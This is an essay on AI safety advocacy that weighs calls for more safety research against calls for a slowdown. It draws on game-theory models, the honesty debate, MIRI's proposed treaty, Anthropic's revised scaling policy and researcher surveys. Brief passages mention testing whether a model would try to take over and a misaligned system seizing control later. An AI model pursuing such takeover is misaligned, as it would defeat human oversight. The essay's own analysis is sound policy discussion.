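Each player now does best by copying the other, still building if the other builds but holding back if the other holds back.

With these payoffs, holding back together makes sense only if the chance of destruction is above 45 percent, and most AI researchers put it much lower. But Grace chose the numbers for convenience, and she notes that human extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as paying for the research. If each player loses 1,000 units from destruction instead of ten, the threshold drops to just under 1 percent, well below the median researcher's estimate. But if a player is sure that the other will build, building is the better choice unless destruction is at least 90 percent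 likely, however terrible it would be, because the other player has already exposed them both to it.

These games support the slowdown message because each player needs to know that building is dangerous, and also that the other player knows it and might hold back. A company head who is privately frightened but says only that safety deserves more research gives competitors no reason to expect restraint. Grace suggests holding back while communicating with the opponent, and doubts that it is wise to hold back silently when the opponent is racing anyway. She doesn't think much of her models, which leave out nearly everything about real companies and governments, but they are enough to show that "someone else will build it" does not settle whether to build it.

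### Persuading people who don't build AI

Grace could not remember having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, although safety advocates who had spent years arguing with AI professors tended to assume that other people would be even harder to convince. A makeup artist ranted to her at length about the dangers of advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago, who agreed with her excitedly, had a book about the future of humanity open on the front seat. She guessed that the most stubborn skeptics are mostly intellectuals close to the safety community, especially on Twitter, who have some status at stake in the argument, and that other people more readily accept that superintelligent robots are probably bad.

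She also thought that most people had never heard the facts that might worry them. Today's AI systems are made by a training process that adjusts an enormous number of connections until the system performs well, and their makers don't understand the result. Many people probably assume instead that somebody programmed these systems line by line, but they could grasp the facts in a minute without knowing any mathematics.

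Conversations in cabs are weak evidence, as Grace would probably admit, since she calls her own guess weak. Drivers tend to be polite to customers, and agreeing with a passenger about robots costs them no money. But her argument requires only that ordinary people be easier to persuade than AI professors, who have careers invested in the field. She had also noticed that people often accept the argument intellectually without changing what they do, and she thought it wasn't hard to help them organize. This is a reason to make a request openly, since people who already agree may be waiting for someone to suggest what to do.

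Advocates who appeal to the public have less control over what the public demands. Grace is fairly relaxed about this because she thinks badly aimed opposition still slows things down. She gives the example of strep A vaccines, which American regulators banned from human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban was bad policy because it delayed valuable medicine, but it suggests that opposition can slow a technology without being well aimed.

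A slowdown can also spread across borders. According to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, American rules on nuclear power seem to have held back nuclear research around the world, though they applied only in the United States, and countries that build new plants still use designs from before 1970. This should encourage anyone who worries that a slowdown in one country would achieve nothing. But the same essay estimates that the rules probably slowed American economic growth. A clumsy campaign against AI could likewise obstruct medical software while leaving the largest training runs alone, and advocates who care about extinction would then have used up a lot of public goodwill on the wrong target.

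### The charge of dishonesty

The case for the slowdown message so far has been that it might work. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), by Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe, who signed with only a first name, argues that people who want a slowdown are also obliged to say so. The two had discussed pauses with investors, politicians and members of the safety community, and kept hearing that it would be great if progress toward AGI stopped, but that this won't happen, so it is better to advocate something feasible. People also told them that anyone who endorses an extreme policy will lose credibility on the feasible one, and that the sensible course is to be tactical while avoiding outright falsehoods.

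Leahy and Gabe call this lying. By their definition, people lie when they hide their beliefs in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever their intentions. Several readers objected to the definition. One said that most people would call this misleading, or at worst a lie by omission, and that the post used a loaded word to win the argument. The same reader pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. Another, who worked in animal advocacy, thought that no social movement would have made any progress if it had refused to compromise or to start from what people already believed.

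The word matters less than the harm that Leahy and Gabe say they suffered. When they asked for a stop, people told them that they were a minority and that most of the safety community thought there was an acceptable way to keep building larger models. The latest evidence was the enthusiasm for "responsible scaling policies", which are conditional commitments by AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had used such a policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. If many supporters of these policies privately wanted a stop, their silence gave politicians a false picture of informed opinion and made the people who did speak up look more eccentric.

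People who want AI development to slow down may not want to be the first to say so. This caution may be reasonable for each person, but their collective silence creates the climate of opinion that makes them cautious. If enough of them spoke at once, each would risk little.

A campaigner for a $15 minimum wage stays honest by answering truthfully when asked about $20. One reader of the post argued that Altman was less forthcoming at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked him about his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then asked about jobs. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry who was testifying beside him, remarked that Altman had never told the senators what his worst fear was. When they asked again, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause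 significant harm to the world". The reader considered this a lie of omission. In Altman's defense, the senators knew about his far more alarming statement because Blumenthal had just brought it up. But a listener who relied on Altman's answer would have thought his views were milder than that statement suggested.

Altman runs a company, and his evasiveness doesn't show that safety researchers are hiding anything. Another reader asked whether most people at the companies, or at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, believed that AGI progress should stop. If they didn't, they were silent because they disagreed, and the reader worried that the new standard would lead others to accuse truthful people of secret dishonesty.

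Some people inside the industry have since explained their positions in these debates. One, who was working on capabilities at OpenAI, considered existential risk well worth worrying about but thought the chance of AI killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades tiny. This person would not support a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits, break promises, and let computing power pile up, ready for use as soon as the pause ended. But they would happily support an advance ban on dangerous superintelligence. Another participant opposed a pause while maintaining that OpenAI employees should feel free to call for one. The charge of lying does not apply to either of them, since both have said what they think, and an advocate who wants their support has to change their minds.

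A third position falls between theirs and the one that Leahy and Gabe describe. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* states publicly that a wiser and better-coordinated civilization would probably be holding back a good deal in building advanced AI, but it treats the feasibility and desirability of restraint in practice as hard questions, especially between countries. The first claim is close to the statement that Leahy and Gabe asked people to make, that all AGI progress would stop in a saner world. A campaigner may find such a statement less useful than they hoped, because people who agree on what a saner world would do can still disagree about what to do now.

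The charge of dishonesty therefore applies to fewer people than it sounds. It fits someone who thinks people should push for a slowdown now but lets a legislator or reader believe otherwise to keep their influence. Leahy and Gabe say they have met many such people, but their evidence is private conversation, so outsiders can't tell how many there are.

Leahy and Gabe even say that people should be honest when they expect honesty to raise the chance of doom. Few people who take extinction seriously will agree. Their practical reasons are better. Employees and outsiders are influenced by what leaders say, and a movement that rewards tactical silence can't easily find out how many of its members agree. Candor may also earn some respect from opponents. When Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development in Time magazine in 2023, a pseudonymous AI commentator known as Roon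 praised his intellectual honesty and looked down on people who privately expect doom but won't say such things. Others attacked Yudkowsky fiercely, so the response to the article doesn't prove that bluntness works.

### What MIRI and PauseAI ask for

Yudkowsky and Soares's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adopted this message late. Yudkowsky had worried that spreading fear would alienate the leading AI companies. In 2022 he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. In 2023 MIRI changed its strategy and began working toward an international agreement to halt progress on AI smarter than people. The change is less of a reversal than it looks, because Yudkowsky had objected to a slowdown by a few careful companies, and a worldwide halt would bind Facebook too.

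MIRI has pointed out that many other organizations are already trying to build coalitions and bargain. Another organization making the same moderate requests would add little, whereas one that asks for what it really wants gives audiences something they can't get elsewhere. If it loses some invitations as a result, the harm is limited because the other organizations will still be invited.

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was the main product of this strategy. MIRI (2025) told potential donors that the purpose was to rally enough "key decision-makers and regular people" to take AI seriously. One MIRI team worked to alert the world, and another helped policymakers work out a response. MIRI's message had not softened by June 2026, when *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (MIRI, 2026) described a global halt as the only future, among those MIRI's researchers had compared, that didn't carry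 an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

MIRI has also written down what it is asking for, which protects it from the complaint that people who want to stop AI have no plan. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an example of an international agreement against the premature creation of superintelligence. In the full proposal, which runs to more than fifty pages, MIRI acknowledges that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would bear costs, verification might leak sensitive information, and some of the new powers could help authoritarian governments. MIRI doesn't expect countries to adopt all this immediately, and offers the agreement as an end point to be reached in stages. By being open about all this, MIRI gives up an advantage of the 2015 letter, which asked for something hardly anyone would object to.

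A demand this large also leads people to examine the record of whoever makes it. A commenter under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* complained that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write AGI as a self-improving program, had mocked the neural networks that now dominate the field, and had played down the importance of computing power. The commenter also thought that language models had turned out to be surprisingly helpful and that the remaining arguments for catastrophe were esoteric. Such mistakes would do less damage to a call for more safety research than to MIRI's message, which requires listeners to believe something close to its claim that catastrophe is the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods.

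MIRI itself is cautious about how well its approach will work. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, it told donors that it planned to try things unlike anything it had done before, so its past work, apart from the book and its publicity, was a poor guide to how well they would work.

PauseAI relies on protests more than on books. One of its organizers argues that gathering in person makes the group a real force, even while the protests are small, because protests draw attention on social media and build a community. The organizer has met people seeking career advice who assume they can do nothing useful until they finish a doctorate, but thinks doctoral students are well placed to start organizing other students right away.

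Advocates can argue openly for a slowdown without asking for everything to stop. In 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team published the scenario *AI 2027*, was promoting a deal in which the United States and China would slow down, verify each other's compliance and be radically open about their AI work. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports his view that superintelligence is probably only a few years away and that none of the default paths through it are safe. He also thinks the economy might still double in size every year under his plan. Listeners who fear losing AI's benefits may find his plan easier to accept than MIRI's proposed halt, if they believe the growth figure.

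## Positions between the two: conditional slowdowns and doubts about mass outreach

Advocates of slower AI development can ask a company to promise now that it will stop development if its models become dangerous before it knows how to handle them. Researchers who think current models are harmless can support this promise, and so can those who expect the company to have to stop next year.

### How the promise works

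A conditional commitment needs a trigger, a test, an action and somebody to check. The trigger is a capability a model might gain, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The test is how the company finds out whether a model can do it. The action might be to stop training larger models until certain safeguards are ready. The checker could be the company itself, an outside auditor or a regulator.

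A weakness in any of these can make the promise useless. If the trigger is vague, a company can argue for months about whether a model has reached it. One forum commenter therefore wanted companies to state which tests they would run, which dangerous abilities they were testing for, and what they would do if a model scored above a stated number.

Anthropic calls its version a responsible scaling policy (RSP), where "scaling" means training larger models with more computing power. It published the first one in September 2023. About a month later, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft it, argued for such policies as an alternative to asking for a pause.

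Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, welcomed public pressure for a pause but thought that companies and governments didn't know how to respond, because the campaigners weren't asking for any particular policy. Anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, so he advised them to campaign for companies to adopt that condition. Those with no such condition want a permanent stop, which he sympathized with but thought unrealistic for the time being. He expected that even a permanent stop would most likely come about through a responsible scaling policy (RSP) with thresholds that are practically impossible to meet.

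Hubinger imagined the policies working in stages. At first, companies would test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried. He thought testers could do this reliably with careful engineering and some extra training of the model, and that a model incapable of taking over the world didn't need to be trustworthy. Once models might be capable of it, testers would have to establish whether a model *would* try, which nobody knew how to do. Hubinger wanted the policies to leave an explicit gap for this test, which researchers would fill when they could understand what goes on inside a model. Meanwhile, governments would make the policies compulsory. A company that reached the dangerous stage without that understanding would have to stop scaling, and would have a strong reason to move its money and staff into safety research.

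Nobody has to feel accused by this request, because it doesn't criticize the models companies are training now. Hubinger pointed out that even people who doubt that language models will ever lead to AGI can accept it, since the restrictions will never apply if those people are right. He also thought companies and governments would much more readily give up value they might have in the future than value they have now.

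This last point is also the main reason to distrust the promise. When a model reaches the trigger, the future value becomes present value, and the company has the same reasons to refuse a pause that it would have had at the start. Hubinger's answer was regulation, because he thought governments were good at dealing with an industry in which 80 percent of companies have adopted a standard and the rest are going ahead without it.

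### Permission to continue

A company that says when it will stop also implies that it may carry on until then. Leahy and Gabe objected to RSPs partly for this reason, since many supporters privately thought that AGI progress should have stopped already. A commenter on Hubinger's post feared that policymakers would think too highly of RSPs, because supporters tended to describe an ideal RSP while the real ones were much weaker. Hubinger replied that he had never thought RSPs were enough on their own and was glad people were making stronger demands.

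The real policies did have large gaps. A participant in the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* said Anthropic's first policy was basically an IOU on the most important questions. Anthropic had described the safeguards for its next generation of models in some detail but left those for much more capable models largely undefined, to be worked out later.

A conditional commitment can be stricter than this. *We're not ready*, another forum post, describes a pause on scaling up language models, building the hardware most useful for large training runs, and making some algorithmic improvements. The pause would end when it was clear how to advance a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume before the risk rose above that level. The post considers it plausible that decades of pauses and small advances would be the right course. The condition for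 pausing has already been met, so in practice this commitment is a demand to stop now.

How much advocates concede to each side therefore depends on where they set the trigger. In his version, Hubinger agrees with supporters of the research message that companies may keep building today's models, and that better safety research is the way out of a future pause. He also agrees with supporters of a slowdown that some models are too dangerous to train, however useful they would be, and that companies should commit to limits before they are tempted to train them.

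### What happened to Anthropic's promise

Anthropic's first policy promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstripped its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise had some of the effects Hubinger hoped for. Anthropic (2026) credits it with making the company build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and with helping it introduce stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, treats these policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. As Anthropic describes them, however, those laws require companies to write and publish plans for managing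 catastrophic risks, which is a much weaker requirement than having to stop.

By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

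The trigger for AI that speeds up AI research caused similar trouble. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this trigger, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than the company would like. Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It thinks the industry should have to make a strong argument that each dangerous kind of model is safe, but Anthropic no longer promises to meet that standard regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, a concern that resembles Alexander's worry about shaming the careful companies. Anthropic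 also doubts that any company could provide the strongest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as currently impossible.

Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can show that the risk of catastrophe is contained or it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is close to having such a model can make a strong argument for safety. It will then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

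Neither commitment applies if a single careless competitor is close behind. People worried about a race would most want somebody to stop in that situation, and it may well be the usual one.

Anthropic did add some checks, including a promise to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger from other companies' models, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve it. If Anthropic removes important information from the public version of a report that covers highly capable models, outside experts with no financial interest in the company must review the report. Outsiders may therefore learn more than before about what Anthropic is doing, although the promise they can hold it to is weaker.

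Anthropic told Business Insider that it made the change because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. A defender writing in a personal capacity, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The defender accepted that people could easily have got the impression of a firmer promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless.

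Both sides may be describing the same policy accurately. A promise that a company can revise still shows what it intends, and this one led to real safeguards. But advocates had presented it as a kind of pause, and a pause does little to counter competition if the company can cancel it when competition gets difficult. A reader who returned to Hubinger's post in early 2025, before the rewrite, had reached much the same conclusion. This reader thought compulsory policies, probably international ones, could be "pauses done right" but voluntary ones couldn't, and no longer saw a likely way to get 80 percent of companies to adopt reasonable ones in time. Hubinger answered, correctly, that government action had always been part of his plan, but advocates had less control over it than over any other part.

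Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, said that Anthropic had told American financial regulators on 10 November 2026 to consider the threshold for AI-accelerated research reached. Under the new policy, the company's own plans for that stage include better security, detailed monitoring of its AI development and outside review, but no automatic stop.

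Anthropic slowed down somewhat at the end of the month, pausing the general release of new advanced models and delaying the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the training delay as a proactive step, not a response to a safety risk, so it is hard to count the delay as Anthropic keeping a conditional promise. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors may therefore tolerate a short delay better than companies fear, though a six-week delay is only weak evidence of this.

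Amodei has also made a much simpler promise, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He makes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues for a slower pace but calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He names no test for that change in the company's beliefs, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it had happened.

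### Restraint without stopping

The safeguards that Anthropic did adopt support a point a commenter had made under Grace's essay, that companies can release a model more or less safely, and agree with one another on good practice, without keeping it off the market. The commenter thought companies could show much more restraint of this kind without seriously harming their interests, and that they lacked good ideas and people to carry them out more than they lacked the willingness to trade speed for safety.

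The same commenter thought Grace used "slowing down AI" too broadly and would have reserved the phrase for slowing improvements in AI capabilities. Holding back a product may not do that, since chips would still get cheaper and researchers would still find better algorithms. An advocate can therefore win many useful safeguards without gaining much time. That may satisfy someone who mainly fears misuse of released models, but it does little for someone who thinks training the next model is itself dangerous.

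### Shah's test

Hubinger thought advocates should ask for something more precise, but Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, doubted that most of them should be doing outreach with either message. He was replying to *Ways to buy time*, in which Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen (2022) called for more alignment researchers to work on delaying AGI. Their suggestions included talking to researchers at the leading companies, demonstrating dangerous behavior in existing models, and holding events where alignment researchers and company researchers could meet. They hoped that researchers who understood how hard alignment is would become more cautious, so they were using something like the research message to get a slowdown.

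Shah thought that about half of their suggestions would do harm if people carried them out badly, which he thought likely. He had asked at least 19 people to make a case for working on alignment, and had argued back. Two made a case he didn't consider clearly flawed. One argued that the risk from AI was more than trivially likely, and the other that it was a speculative worry but worth investigating. Shah guessed from this that about 50 people in the world could make such a case, or perhaps 20 if they had to write it down beforehand and couldn't adjust it in response to his objections.

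The other arguments had various flaws. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, seemed to do basically what its users wanted whenever it was capable of it, and the arguments fairly commonly lacked a good explanation of why a larger version wouldn't do the same. Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, tried a similar experiment and noticed similar problems. People also misquoted the machine-learning literature to him or cited unusual results as settled science.

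The test can't support the figure of 50, which Shah called guesswork. Even if the 19 had been a random sample of some larger group, two passes would be consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 1 to 33 percent. Shah also set the standard and did the marking, and a different expert might have passed different people. One alignment researcher in the thread said he would probably fail now but could learn to pass in one to three months, since people can do useful technical work without ever having to make the general case. Shah agreed that this was possible but didn't expect many to try.

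The test shows that people can know and care about a subject without being able to defend their views on it against an informed skeptic. This matters to anyone planning to send volunteers to talk to AI researchers, who will ask about InstructGPT or its successors. The test is weaker evidence about whether volunteers would persuade those researchers, because Shah measured the quality of arguments and not their effects. He thought bad arguments might well persuade people, and this worried him more than the possibility that they would fail to.

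Both arguments that passed were also modest. They support spending more on safety research, but an advocate would need to add a good deal to either one to justify stopping the largest training runs. Someone who argues for a slowdown to experts probably faces a harder test than the one most of Shah's 19 failed.

### A slowdown won through false beliefs

Shah considered whether wide outreach might still work by creating a general feeling that AI is dangerous, which would lead to political pressure for a slowdown. He didn't like a plan that amounted to creating a "mass delusion of incorrect beliefs" and hoping that the extra years would help. He expected the most viral demonstration of an AI failure, not the most accurate one, to dominate the discussion.

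Chan thought Shah was underestimating the value of a general sense that the risk is real. Shah agreed that it could make people more willing to bear costs for safety, including delay, but said it depended on what they thought the risk was. If people came to believe that AI systems are too unreliable for high-stakes uses, they might agree to keep AI away from nuclear weapons, but then ignore warnings about general-purpose models because nobody is using those for anything so important.

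A slowdown won in this way might target the wrong systems, or end when people discovered that they had been given a false reason for it. Grace is less worried about badly aimed opposition because she thinks it slows things down anyway. She and Shah disagree partly because Shah also doubted that time is valuable in itself. In the discussion of Grace's essay, he argued that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a slowdown, which could make it easier for a misaligned system to take over later. He also expected restrictions to fall mostly on companies that talk openly about AGI and employ safety teams, and to miss those that claim to be building mere tools.

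Nicholas Kross returned to the thread in January 2024 and thought events had partly vindicated Shah. It seemed to him that educated, left-leaning people online now dismissed talk of extinction as hype from technology companies. But he also suggested an argument that ordinary people could accept without believing anything false. He noted that companies are trying to build something smarter than humans, and that the best experts disagree about whether it will be safe. Stopping might prove an unnecessary delay, but continuing might lead to human extinction, so a person can reasonably ask the companies to stop until somebody knows more.

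This argument doesn't require the speaker to predict how a larger InstructGPT would behave, a question that some of Shah's 19 couldn't answer well. It does require listeners to trust that the experts' disagreement is serious, because a few experts will call almost any technology dangerous. An advocate would still need to explain why these experts deserve attention, and that might lead back to the arguments that Shah found people making badly.

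### Working inside the companies

Shah approved of the other half of the suggestions, such as safety standards and coordination between companies, but thought people should pursue them by joining the companies' safety and governance teams. Staff can discuss confidential work with their colleagues, and they know which standards a company could realistically adopt, which outsiders have to guess.

Chan agreed that joining such a team was one of the best ways to gain time, and that the average attempt at direct outreach would probably do slight harm. But he thought that some people were much better at writing and teaching than at research, and that many earlier criticisms of the companies' alignment plans had failed for reasons a good writer could fix. Those criticisms addressed plans that nobody at the companies was using, in unfamiliar terms, and appeared where few people at the companies would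 read them. He knew perhaps five to ten people who could explain and criticize OpenAI's approach properly. By the end of the exchange he had accepted Shah's main claim that hundreds of people couldn't usefully do this work, though a few could do it well.

*Ways to buy time* warned that people who join AI companies out of concern about safety can end up speeding up capabilities. Shah replied that the evidence for this was about people in capabilities jobs. Jacob Coxon, who had that kind of job, spent three years training models at OpenAI and a few months at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026, accusing both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) quotes him as saying that only political action will slow the companies down, and that he would like to do safety research but thinks there isn't enough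 time.

Coxon didn't work on a safety team, so his experience tests Shah's advice only indirectly. The history of Anthropic's promise to pause is a better test, and its results are mixed. People inside the company wrote a policy that led to stronger safeguards and influenced competitors, as Shah would have hoped, but they couldn't keep the promise once the company's leaders decided that it no longer made sense.

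Shah agrees with those who ask for more safety research that good safety work matters most, but he doubts that getting more people to ask for it will produce much. In his experience, someone who says that AI safety is good usually doesn't go on to do anything about it. Like those who ask for slower development, he thinks that companies should agree on standards and that public concern could make them more willing to wait.

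He predicted in 2022 that many more people would take AI risk seriously as the technology became more vivid to them, and he saw his own job as adding some good beliefs to the "oncoming deluge". That prediction makes his advice about outreach harder to accept, because if the public is going to hear about AI risk from somebody, the few people who can explain it well have a reason to spend some of their time outside the companies.

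## How AI researchers respond to each message

Byrnes predicted that telling researchers to stop building AI will make them stop listening to anyone who worries about it. Testing this would require giving the research message to one group of researchers and the slowdown message to a similar group, then comparing how they behave. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Surveys have measured whether researchers agree with each message, but they test the prediction less directly, because people can disagree with a request without resenting it. Agreement still matters, since a researcher who already wants slower progress is unlikely to take offense when a campaigner asks for it.

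### Two questions from one survey

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. In October 2023 it emailed researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15 percent, took part (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

AI Impacts asked 1,329 AI researchers how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with now. It defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimizing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. Its examples included making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to understand, studying long-term existential risks, and policy research on how the public could benefit most from AI. Half the researchers also saw an example about reducing bias, but their answers were not noticeably different.

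AI Impacts also asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Priority of safety research | More or much more | 70% |
| | About the same, less or much less | 30% |
| Preferred pace of AI progress | Much faster | 15.6% |
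| | Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| | Current speed | 26.9% |
| | Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| | Much slower | 4.8% |

Twice as many researchers wanted more safety research as wanted slower progress. If the people who answered each question were typical of the whole sample, at least 35 percent of respondents wanted more safety research but did not prefer a slower pace. An advocate who gave the research message to 100 such researchers would find that 70 already agreed. With the slowdown message, about 35 would agree and 38 would want the opposite. Only five would choose "much slower", the answer closest to a pause. (Grace has argued publicly for slowing AI down, so it is to her credit that she published numbers this inconvenient for her side.)

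The two questions aren't equally demanding, however. More safety research requires no sacrifice from the respondents, and some of them might get the grants. The definition of safety research is also broad enough that people could answer "more" without having extinction in mind. In another part of the survey, 86 percent said that the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario listed. The 70 percent figure therefore probably overstates support for research on existential risk in particular.

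AI Impacts also asked respondents about a problem closer to alignment, using a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system gives people exactly what they ask for, not what they want. Of those who answered, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems. An advocate who wants researchers to move into alignment would therefore still have to persuade some who already agree that the problem is serious.

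In the pace question, any change in speed would affect everyone equally, so respondents could ignore the worry that a careless company or a foreign government would take the lead. They couldn't ignore it in a real campaign, so fewer might support a slowdown. But the question may also have missed some support for a slowdown, because it covered all AI progress. A researcher who wanted better software for reading X-rays but fewer enormous training runs had no way to say so. AI Impacts also didn't ask what respondents would accept as a precaution. Someone who felt most optimistic about the current speed might still be willing to wait a year.

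The people who replied may also have cared more about the future of AI than those who ignored the email. AI Impacts compared the response rates of different groups and found most of them similar, but it couldn't learn the opinions of people who never answered. If the sample leans toward worried researchers, both shares are probably too high. The difference between the shares is probably more reliable than either one alone.

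### Before and after the 2023 pause letter

AI Impacts ran very similar surveys of AI researchers in the summer of 2022, several months before the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, and in October 2023. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 68 percent wanted more safety research in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. That share should have fallen if the letter had turned researchers against the whole subject.

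Only 263 people answered the question in 2022, so with sampling error the true change could be anything from a fall of about four points to a rise of about eight. A small backlash is possible, but a large one is hard to reconcile with these numbers unless something else hid it. The launch of ChatGPT between the two surveys could have done so by making some researchers more worried about safety while the letter irritated others.

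The same comparison gives the research message only weak support. In 2016, the year after the Future of Life Institute's first open letter, 49 percent of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority. That share rose 19 points over the next six years, while most advocates were asking for research and hardly anyone prominent was asking for a pause. The research message may have caused the rise, but researchers could also have changed their minds by using AI systems, which became far more capable over those years.

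Other answers did not change consistently between 2022 and 2023. On a question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the share of respondents giving at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48 to 38 percent, but respondents also gave slightly lower probabilities to extremely good outcomes. When AI Impacts asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the median answer stayed at 5 percent and the mean rose from 15.7 to 16.2 percent. The drop on the first question therefore may not reflect a backlash against the pause letter.

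AI Impacts also asked researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. In 2022, 59 percent said almost entirely or to a large extent, as did 55 percent in 2023. More than half of researchers already held this view before the letter, which evidently didn't convince many more of them. Their view makes outreach harder for any advocate from outside the field, whichever message they choose.

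### Surveys from 2024 to 2026

AI Impacts collected answers for its next survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the project invited 19,874 researchers and got 2,052 responses, about 10 percent. The project analyzed 1,580 of these after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes the results in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

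Researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of human power had doubled, from 5 to 10 percent. The doubling overstates the change, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Whatever resentment the pause letter caused, researchers gave the danger at least as much weight over a year later as they had before. These estimates don't show what researchers think about the pace of development, though, since a researcher who becomes more worried may conclude only that safety needs more money.

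A newer but much smaller survey did cover slowing down. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 authors of AI papers online in early October 2026, and nearly 40 percent wanted development of the most advanced AI systems to slow down. Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, so some may well have wanted a slowdown without expecting a catastrophe. Nearly two-thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

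*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the Cybernews survey, with those who want development to stop added to those who want it to slow down, so counting the two as independent results would be unwise.

Support may have grown since 2023, when 35 percent preferred slower progress, but comparing that result with these figures is weak evidence of it. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of nearly ten points either way, and an online survey by a news outlet may be much less representative than a random sample. The question was also narrower, since a slowdown in "the most advanced" systems would not affect most researchers' own work, which should make it easier for them to support.

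The slowdown message would affect researchers at the frontier developers most directly, but the large surveys reach few of them. The organizers of the 2024 survey thought they had probably undercounted these researchers, because frontier developers now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Interviews have reached some of them. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, some at universities and others at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports that 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

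The interviewees disagreed about when this might happen and what governments should do. Those at universities were more skeptical of explosive progress than those at frontier developers. Some explained why a proposed remedy might be worse than the problem. An advocate who assumes that company researchers have never thought about the danger will therefore often be wrong. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 company employees, asks the American government to help develop the means to control the pace of automated AI development. Interviews with 25 people can't show how common these opinions are, and the employees who signed may differ from those who didn't.

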